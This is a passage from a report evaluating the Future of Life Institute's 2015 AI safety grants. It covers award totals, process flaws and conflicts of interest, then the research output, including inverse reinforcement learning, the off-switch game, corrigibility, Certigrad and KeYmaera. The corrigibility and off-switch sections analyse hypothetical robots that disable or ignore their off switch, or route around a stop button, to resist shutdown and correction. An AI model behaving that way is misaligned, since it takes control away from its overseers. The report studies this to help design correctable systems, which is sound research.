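| Policy | Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism | Which AI safety work to fund first | $119,670 |
| Policy | Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Paths to superintelligence and their risks | $100,000 |
| Policy | Katja Grace, MIRI | Forecasting AI progress | $49,310 |
| Policy | Bart Selman, Cornell | Limits on growth beyond human-level AI | $24,950 |
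| Law | Michael Wellman, Michigan | AI threats to the financial system | $200,000 |
| Law | Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Law | Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Law | Peter Asaro, The New School | Liability for harm by autonomous systems | $116,974 |
| Law | Michael Webb, Stanford | Tax policy on the way to full automation | $76,318 |
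| Education | Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Education | Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning skills for AI students | $111,757 |
| Education | Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | Summer programme for gifted high-school students | $88,050 |
| Education | Moshe Vardi, Rice | Summit on AI and the future of work | $69,000 |

In its call, FLI had also roughly forecast how it would divide the money. The shares awarded add up to 101% because of rounding.

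| Heading | Expected share | Awards | Total | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 23 | $3,806,883 | 57% |
| Policy | 20% | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 5 | $655,210 | 10% |
| Education | 15% | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

The forecast was reasonably good for computer science. FLI's call put machine ethics under law and ethics. Counting the awards to Conitzer, Rossi and Weld, which total $675,000, under that heading would lower computer science's share to 47% and raise the share for law, ethics and economics to 20%.

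Policy exceeded its expected share because of a single award of $1.5 million to the Oxford–Cambridge centre. This was the top of the range for a centre and 22% of all the money. The other four policy grants together made up 4%. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that hers, together with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website.

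Education got less than half of what FLI had expected, though FLI had told applicants that the split would depend on the number and quality of proposals. Nearly half of the education money went to two programmes run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. One was a workshop for 45 AI students, and the other was the summer programme for high-school students, an audience FLI had not suggested.

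Published totals for the 2015 grants differ mostly because they count different things. The $11 million in FLI's announcement covers the whole programme, including Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution. The $7 million in the same announcement is the total for the 37 awards, rounded up. The $7.1 million in the annual report is closer to the $7,186,000 available for the round, counting Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's grant. FLI does not explain the $6.5 million on its programme page. That figure may leave out money that grantees never received, since later instalments depended on progress.

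### Problems with the process

Open Philanthropy was "very impressed" by the applicants and happy with the panel's decisions. It also published a list of faults, which it considered minor. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. In its 2017 update, it added that some had worried about who was on the review panel. It thought FLI should have taken more advice from people who had run grant competitions in AI.

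FLI's advice about budgets was probably the most consequential fault. In an email to applicants, FLI predicted a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and another significant increase at $100,000. It suggested that applicants might start small and seek follow-up grants, which it hoped to offer "in the near future", but its next AI safety round came in 2018.

Applicants seem to have kept their budgets small, or the panel cut them. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000, the bottom of the range in the call, and half were for $125,000 or less. In 2017, Open Philanthropy was surprised at how little several of the projects cost. Many ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected to pay for one graduate student.

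Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because a full proposal was a lot of work for such a small grant, but none of them did. Other applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the rounds. Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask them why, but it suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. It also suspected that small budgets might explain why deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was under-represented.

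Only two of the project summaries, Li's and Sotala's, mention deep learning by name, though it was already transforming image and speech recognition. Those two grants came to $141,642, or 2% of the money. Some of the other projects could still apply to neural networks, since a method for detecting failures need not be specific to one kind of system.

Open Philanthropy was also in an awkward position. FLI wanted its help judging proposals, which required frankness about their weaknesses, but also wanted its money, which gave FLI a reason to praise them. FLI shared all the proposals and the panel's written reports, but when Open Philanthropy read the first-round proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than it had expected from FLI's figures.

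### Overlapping roles

Several people who helped define the research later received grants to do it. Russell helped draft the research priorities document and, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, drafted the open letter with Dewey and Tegmark. He then won the largest project grant. Five of the people whom Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thanked for feedback on the priorities document also received grants: Dietterich, Parkes, Roff, Rossi and Selman. Together with Russell, they received $1,179,595, or 18% of the total.

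This objection is weak when applied to the five advisers. Commenting on a public document is a slight connection, and few established academics had thought about the subject in 2015. Dietterich was president of the AAAI, and Rossi was president of the main international AI conference. Excluding the advisers would have removed some of the best-qualified applicants. The objection to Russell is stronger, because he helped write the description of what FLI would fund.

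The centre grant raises a more serious question about conflicts of interest. Bostrom won the only centre grant, which was more than four times the size of the next largest award. He sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, as did Musk, the main donor (Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists both). Bostrom also directed FHI, where Dewey worked while he was helping to administer the round.

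No published account suggests that Bostrom or Dewey had a vote on it, and Bostrom was an obvious candidate to lead such a centre. But FLI kept its reviewers' names secret, as funders usually do, and its call and FAQ included no rule for reviewers with ties to an applicant, so outsiders cannot check how FLI handled the conflict.

Open Philanthropy disclosed much more about its own staff. Nick Beckstead, who took part in its decision, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey's. He was also a research associate at FHI and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which submitted two proposals. MIRI's former director, Luke Muehlhauser, worked for GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. MIRI's current director shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. MIRI submitted two proposals, and both apparently won, since the list of awards has two MIRI entries.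 One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy.

These ties matter because Open Philanthropy is the main outside source on how the grants were chosen. It judged that the panel had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety groups, but its staff had personal connections with several of those groups. Dewey, who had helped to run the round, later joined Open Philanthropy as its programme officer for AI risk, and his opinions make up much of its 2017 assessment of the round.

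## What did the grants on human preferences and control produce?

Five of the 2015 project grants paid for research on how a machine could learn what people want, and how people could stop it if it learned the wrong thing. FLI called these problems validity and control. The grants totaled $1,069,939, or 16% of the round, and went to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, Owain Evans at Oxford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, Vincent Conitzer at Duke, and MIRI.

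Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, and the Future of Life Institute has published a list of 43 papers by its grantees, most from 2016. These records link papers to the grants but don't show how much of the work a grant paid for, and several of the papers had other funders too.

### A reward that only the human knows

In his proposal, Russell promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", the method of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) carried out that plan in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They thanked FLI, DARPA and other funders, and the paper is on FLI's list.

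"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's goals by watching them. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself, rather than to want the person to have it. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot where the spare supplies are.

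Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both players observe the state and choose an action. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their two actions and θ. The robot can do well only by giving the human what she wants, so it has a reason to learn θ and she has a reason to help the robot learn it.

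The paper's example is a small office-supplies business. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

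In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Making one of each, followed by 50 more of each, is worth 51 whatever θ is. Making two staples, followed by 90 more, is worth 92(1 − θ), which equals 51 at the lower limit, when θ is 41/92. A robot that expects an efficient expert can therefore misread a person who is trying to teach it.

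Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot learned from a demonstration which parts of a grid were valuable. One simulated human went straight to the best spot, and another chose a route that would inform the robot. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the informative route gave better results on every measure. The experiment involved no real people, so it supports the mathematics but is weak evidence about how users teach.

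The main practical difficulty is computing the best strategies. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved that the players need to keep track only of the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most team problems with private information, though still hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

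The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises a more basic objection. If the two players could agree on a strategy beforehand, the human could send θ to the robot in code, and the robot could use ordinary reinforcement learning. The hard part in practice is that people cannot write θ down. CIRL is therefore more convincing as a definition of the problem than as a method for solving it.

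### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers asked whether a robot of this kind would let people switch it off. Some people had argued that a machine would resist only if someone programmed it to preserve itself. Russell replied that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The researchers formulated this dispute as a problem they could solve. They thanked FLI, Open Philanthropy and several other funders.

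The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is uncertain. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot instead leaves its off switch alone and defers to a human who always decides correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

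Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. Deferring is better than acting only when e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 1.

The same calculation for more confident robots gives this table.

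| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate at which deferring stops winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the robot defers to the human only if the human is less likely to be wrong. This is reasonable if the robot knows its own error rate, but worrying if it is overconfident.

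Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision gives the robot information about U without any penalty for waiting. If the robot treated her decision as a random event, like a lightning strike that might cut its power, it would gain nothing by waiting.

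"The Off-Switch Game" also covers people who make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value, U, is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C). Here π′ is how fast the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement raise the incentive, while an expected value far from zero lowers it. The paper does not recommend that a robot always defer. Its example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

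Designers can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. "The Off-Switch Game" found that this loss grew with the number of actions available to the robot. The paper also pointed out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

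### When the robot has the wrong reward

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about human preferences are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed what can happen if they are not. MIRI supported Carey's research.

In his main example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ = 1, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. All other outcomes are worth at most 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

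An off switch that the robot can ignore does not help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is better at both possible values, so it expects to gain by ignoring the switch. A switch that shuts the robot down regardless of its calculations works much better. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

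In the terms of the 2015 research priorities document, the proof of φ → ψ is correct, but the assumption φ is false. This is a serious objection because people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed faulty models as a subject for later work. As a remedy, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot obey at first and check whether its model predicted the orders it received. Carey replied that a system that checks for some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind.

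Another 2017 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions that beliefs are normally distributed and that human errors follow one particular pattern, both of which it described as typically unrealistic. Its rule applies to any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and needs only five statistics.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled a human with limited rationality who sends the machine messages about her preferences. They again found that the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though, since Carey's robot is uncertain and still ignores the switch.

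*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as a special case of a longer interaction in which an AI system repeatedly chooses between acting alone and asking a human. The system's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned, so nobody has to build in uncertainty about human preferences. This is closer to how companies train AI systems, but a system trained on badly chosen rewards could learn to ask at the wrong times.

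The most direct recent reply from the CIRL tradition is about robots that people cannot correct even though the code has no bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the person can put a block on top or at the side. The shape she wants needs the block at the side, but the other shape could use it in either position.

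She puts the block at the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she would always make this move if she wanted the shape she has in mind, and half the time if she wanted the other. If it first gave her shape a probability of b, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 25% rises only to 40%, so the robot completes the wrong shape. If she had put the block on top, the robot would have placed the next one at the side and also completed the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this outcome if b starts below one third.

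The remedy is for the robot to treat her move as a deliberate signal, an idea that *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) had developed from psychological models of teaching. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so the robot can rule that shape out when she puts the block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in a particular class of games, but say that exact solutions remain intractable in general.

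This is an improvement, but it does not answer Carey's objection, because the person's true goal must still be among those the robot considers, and the robot must score each of them correctly. In 2026, CIRL is an active area of theory, and its strongest results still depend on these assumptions.

### MIRI's toy models of corrigibility

MIRI wanted to design a "corrigible" machine, one that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong. Its proposal compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 model of a multistage rocket, which helped people study spaceflight long before they could build such a rocket. MIRI hoped a toy model of a corrigible agent would help AI research in a similar way.

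The starting point was *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky that predates the grant. Carey lists the four conditions it set for a corrigible system. The system should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, have no incentive to stop anyone from pressing it, have no incentive to press it itself, and build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

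The obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 100 for continuing to work and 0 for being switched off. If its programmers raise the reward for shutting down to 200, it will try to get itself switched off, but if they raise it to exactly 100, it will have no preference. Researchers call this utility indifference, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described it as the best that Soares and his co-authors had achieved.

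Carey showed that indifference is fragile, using the example of a robot that could go around its stop button. If the detour left the robot slightly worse off, it stayed within reach of the button and the human could stop it. If the detour left it slightly better off, perhaps because it could reuse the button's parts, it avoided the button and the human lost control. Continually adjusting the robot's reward to keep it indifferent creates another problem, because its preferences no longer determine what it does. The designers could make it defer to the human whenever its options tied, but they would always tie, so it would always defer and lose its autonomy.

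According to FLI's list of publications, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor wrote four posts in this area on an online research forum during the grant, including *A first look at the hard problem of corrigibility* (2015). She also wrote a workshop paper, *Quantilizers* (2016), about limiting the damage from a wrong goal. A quantilizer ranks a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by how well they serve its goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of always taking the best.

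With q at 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original set. If an ordinary person would choose some disastrous plan once in a million times, the quantilizer would choose it at most once in 100,000. A machine that always maximised its score would choose the plan every time if it scored highest. The limit is useful only if disastrous plans are rare in the original set, and the risk adds up over repeated choices. Quantilizing also doesn't make the machine accept correction, so it is only a partial substitute for corrigibility.

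Another paper on FLI's list, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, was closer to practice. They treated an interruption as temporarily forcing a learning system to behave differently, and identified learning algorithms that would still learn the best behaviour for their task, as if they had never been interrupted. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) grouped this paper with work on indifference and contrasted it with CIRL, which relies on uncertainty.

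MIRI used its models to make the problem more precise and rule out some simple solutions, but it did not produce a corrigible agent. Most of its other papers on FLI's list deal with logic and self-reference. In 2024, MIRI prioritized policy and public communication over technical research. The four conditions are still a useful test in 2026, and nobody has a general design that meets them all.

### People who procrastinate or are mistaken

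CIRL addresses how a robot should learn from someone who knows what she wants and acts on it, while Evans studied people who do not reliably do so. An ordinary preference-learning program would infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke. If the program treats the lapses as random noise, more data will only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled two reasons why people's choices can fail to reflect their preferences: false beliefs and a bias towards immediate rewards. All three credited FLI's grant by number, and two also had military research funding.

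They modeled the bias as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the same person initially prefers to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

People with this bias may or may not foresee its effects. In the paper's example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and gives in. She is "naive" because she expected her priorities to stay the same. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated". She knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

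The program models many possible people, each with a set of tastes, beliefs about which shops are open, a degree of impatience, a level of random error, and a type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated). It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which people are most probable. Alice's route suggests that she likes the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop. If she liked it much more, she would have resisted the doughnuts, and if she liked it less, she would not have set out for the café.

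Evans and his co-authors tested the program against human judgement. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two routes and gave the highest ratings to those in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker believed. The program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route.

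In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the person really preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model without the bias would predict a preference for doughnuts. The result is good evidence that people do not simply count choices, but only weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the café, since 54% of 50 is 27, two more than half.

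The project had promised to use real-world data and to compare the program's inferences with people's own judgements of what they wanted. For this paper, Evans and colleagues instead used cartoon walkers on a grid and asked strangers to judge them. They named more realistic settings and a better standard than strangers' opinions as priorities for further work. The grant also supported an online textbook, *AgentModels.org*. Evans won a second FLI grant in 2018.

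In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a deeper difficulty. The same behaviour can come from a rational person with one set of wishes or a biased person with different ones, and they argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Evans's program avoids this by assuming which biases people might have, so its conclusions depend on those assumptions.

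The question is still open in 2026, and Russell's own group is still working on it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who make poor choices at first and improve with practice. It proves that some methods can recover such a person's preferences under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

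### Acting as an overseer would

Christiano's $50,000 project took a more direct approach. In his project summary, published by the Future of Life Institute, he proposed a machine guided by what a human operator would have done if she had been involved. This was a compromise between having a person approve every decision, which is safe but slow, and letting a machine pursue a goal on its own, when that goal may be the wrong one. An assistant that handles someone's email, for example, would predict how she would want it to deal with each message and ask her only occasionally.

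He identified two problems. The machine might predict the operator wrongly and do harm, and some tasks would be too complicated for her to judge without help.

The main link to later AI systems is Christiano, the lead author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper by researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. One co-author, Dario Amodei, had reviewed proposals for FLI's 2015 round. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a machine's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers and used its predictions to train the machine. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Companies later used the same basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

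The ideas are related, since in both a prediction of human judgement guides the machine when no human is watching. But FLI's list of grantee publications includes nothing by Christiano, the 2017 research took place at company laboratories, and other researchers had already trained systems on human comparisons. The evidence supports saying that FLI gave a small early grant to one of the main developers of RLHF, but not that the grant produced RLHF.

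Russell's project also has an indirect link to the method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* credits CIRL with two insights that helped motivate its plan for training machines on human feedback.

By 2026, RLHF is routine enough for Lazarski and Fernández Fisac to call it conventional. They also criticise it for rewarding answers people approve of when they see them, without accounting for what happens later. Christiano's second problem, how people can oversee work they cannot evaluate unaided, has become more pressing as AI systems have grown more capable.

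### Moral judgement and kidney exchange

Conitzer's team of computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists asked how a machine should handle moral questions. Most AI systems compare only the consequences of actions, but people also care about rights, promises, motives and family roles. The team planned to use surveys and machine learning to find out which moral features matter to people, and then build those features into an AI system.

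FLI's list includes the team's *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a paper in a conference track for speculative ideas. The paper discusses two ways to avoid writing a separate set of moral rules for every application. One is to extend game theory to represent features such as a betrayal of trust, and the other is to train a program to generalise from people's moral judgements.

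Members of the team tried the second approach on a real problem in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), whose lead author was Rachel Freedman. The study closely follows the plan in Conitzer's proposal, but it came out too late for FLI's list, so the list can't be used to check whether the grant paid for it.

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. If Ann's donor matches Bob and Bob's donor matches Ann, they can swap. An algorithm searches a large pool for the combination of swaps that gives the most transplants. Often several combinations tie, and there has to be a way to choose between them.

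The researchers first asked people which facts about patients should count in deciding who gets a kidney. They then described patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These three traits give eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Participants chose which patient in a pair should receive the kidney, and the researchers used their answers to give each kind of patient a weight. In the model they used, someone chooses patient i over patient j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). With weights of 1 and 0.25, for example, four people in five would choose the first patient.

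The algorithm used the weights only to choose between combinations with the same number of transplants, so they never reduced the total. In simulations, the weights still significantly changed who received a kidney, compared with an algorithm without priorities. The exact weights mattered little as long as the order of the eight kinds of patient stayed the same. That is encouraging for using surveys to set priorities, since an order is easier to estimate than precise numbers.

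The study does not show that the participants' order was morally right. People may favour light drinkers because they blame heavy drinkers for their illness, and a doctor or an ethicist might reject that reason. In his original proposal, Conitzer recognised that bias distorts moral judgements and hoped that comparing them with a machine's output would help people notice the bias. But a machine trained on average opinion would be more likely to repeat a bias that most people share.

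By 2024, Conitzer was applying the same concern to chatbots. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, he, Freedman, Russell and others argued that developers who train a system on many people's ratings are already combining conflicting opinions, often without choosing a rule for doing so. They recommended drawing better rules from social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of making collective decisions. The theory can show which rules treat people's opinions consistently, but someone still has to decide whose opinions to count.

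## What did the grants on proof, robustness and explanation produce?

While the grants on human preferences dealt with machines that might pursue the wrong goal, ten other computer science projects from 2015 dealt with more familiar failures, such as bugs, data unlike what the system learned from, attacks, and decisions that nobody can explain. These ten projects received $1,597,144, about 24% of the round. Four sought proofs or mathematical guarantees, four sought ways to handle unfamiliar data, one worked on explanation and one worked on security.

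There is no public evidence that companies use the algorithms or software from these grants on the large models of 2025 and 2026. The reasons differ by method.

### Certigrad

Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 for a project listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* as "Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems". His proposal started from the fact that machine learning programs with bugs often still work fairly well. A wrong formula may only make a program learn a little worse, and its programmers may blame the data. Aiken planned to have a computer check proofs that several algorithms for updating probabilities were correct.

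The Future of Life Institute's list of grantee papers includes nothing by Aiken. The most likely result of his project is Certigrad, a machine-learning system that Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, described as the first to be developed with machine-checkable proofs. All three worked at Stanford, and they used the method in Aiken's proposal, though on a different algorithm. They thanked FLI for grant 2016-158712 but didn't say who held it. FLI therefore supported Certigrad, but the link to Aiken is an inference. Percy Liang had his own FLI grant, and the grant number begins with 2016, whereas the University of Melbourne's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* lists another first-round grant as 2015-144961.

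A program trains a neural network by adjusting its numbers using a gradient, which shows how much the network's error would change if each number changed slightly. When a model makes random choices as it runs, the program can only sample the gradient. Selsam and his co-authors proved that Certigrad's samples are unbiased, meaning that their average over all the random choices equals the true gradient. For example, if a coin toss gives a sample of 2 or 6, the true gradient must be 4. A faulty program that gave 2 or 5 would still learn something, so testing might miss the fault.

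They wrote both the program and the proof in Lean, proof-assistant software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Their introductory example is the function log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). If a programmer typed 1/(1 + eˣ) instead, a test at x = 0 would pass because both formulas give 0.5 there. At x = 2, the right answer is 0.88 and the programmer's is 0.12. Lean reduces the claim that the code is correct to the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which nobody can prove because it is false for most x. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have typed. While building Certigrad, the researchers found two errors this way in a short piece of code that they had thought was simple.

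A proof is reliable only if its axioms are correct. Selsam and colleagues gave the example of the rule x/x = 1. If someone forgets to exclude x = 0, Lean will accept a proof that 0 = 1, and then a proof of anything. They had knowingly left some conditions out of their own first draft. Restoring those conditions added two assumptions to the theorem but didn't change the program.

Certigrad was also fast enough to use. The researchers used it to train a small model on images of handwritten digits, with two processor cores, and compared it with the same model in TensorFlow, Google's standard software. The error fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proof adds no time to training, because Lean checks it once, during development.

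The theorem has the form φ → ψ from the research priorities document, and φ is not quite true of a real computer because it assumes exact real numbers, which computers round. It also assumes that Eigen, the unverified library Certigrad used to multiply matrices, works correctly. Selsam and his co-authors acknowledged both gaps and thought that further verification could close them. The larger limit is that ψ guarantees only that the gradients are correct. If its objective rewarded dumping and re-collecting dirt, a robot vacuum cleaner trained with correct gradients would learn to do that as efficiently as it would learn to clean.

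This is the main reason Certigrad would do little for the safety of large models, even if someone scaled it up. But researchers are still developing the approach. *TorchLean* (2026) uses a newer version of Lean to define, run and verify neural networks written in the style of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. It cites studies showing that many failures come from ordinary mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, which proof assistants are good at catching.

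Work on proof is also still unusual. The British research agency ARIA, in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024), found that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned terms related to proof or similar formal methods. Most researchers test their systems on benchmarks instead. ARIA supports work on proof but concedes in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible". It hopes instead that AI can help people write specifications for particular tasks and find solutions that can be certified.

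### Vehicles and self-modifying machines

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon focused on a narrower set of systems, the cars, aircraft and robots in which a computer makes decisions and physics determines the results (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, 2016). His program KeYmaera helps engineers prove that such a system stays safe.

A simple case shows what such a proof involves. A car moving at speed v that can brake at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the computer decides only once a second, the car may cover another 20 metres before it starts to brake, so the computer must brake whenever an obstacle is less than 60 metres away. The proof covers every speed, and an AI system can do the rest of the driving as long as it obeys the braking rule. On ice, where braking might be half as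 strong, the car would need 100 metres, and the original proof would no longer apply.

Engineers had already used KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. According to the Future of Life Institute, this took "non-negligible effort", which was worthwhile for a system used around the world but would not be for most others. Platzer's grant was meant to reduce that effort. The institute credits the grant with a 2016 paper on proof certificates that other software can check independently, and with major contributions to KeYmaera X, the program's successor. KeYmaera X is the only software release listed on the institute's page for the round. It suits machines whose motion engineers can describe in equations, so there is little it can analyse in a language model that answers questions.

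Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to work on a much more distant problem, the obstacle from Gödel's theorem that stops a machine from proving that its successor's proofs are reliable. Other researchers had found partial solutions, but only on paper. Kumar proposed to build toy agents that used these solutions inside a theorem prover, partly to encourage improvements to existing provers, which handled self-reference badly. Translating a paper proof into software is a good test of the proof because no steps can be skipped.

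FLI lists no paper by Kumar, though he may have finished one too late for the list. He and Daniel Selsam attended a MIRI workshop on self-reference and formal verification in April 2016.

Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA received $196,650 to try the opposite approach. He argued that proofs about self-improving machines rest on idealised assumptions and so do not prove "much at all". His systems would make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supported. FLI credits his project with four papers, but one of them, the technical report *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, appeared in 2013, two years before the grants. A paper's inclusion on FLI's list therefore does not prove that a grant paid for the work.

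Companies now decide whether a new model is fit for release mostly by testing it. This practice is closer to Steunebrink's attitude than to Kumar's, although neither project had an obvious influence on it.

### Certificates for probabilities

Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 to develop ways to guarantee the accuracy of probability estimates. A self-driving car, for instance, might need to estimate the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact methods become too slow as the number of uncertain facts grows. Approximate methods are faster, but in most cases nobody can say how wrong they might be. Ermon wanted fast methods that came with "certificates" of accuracy.

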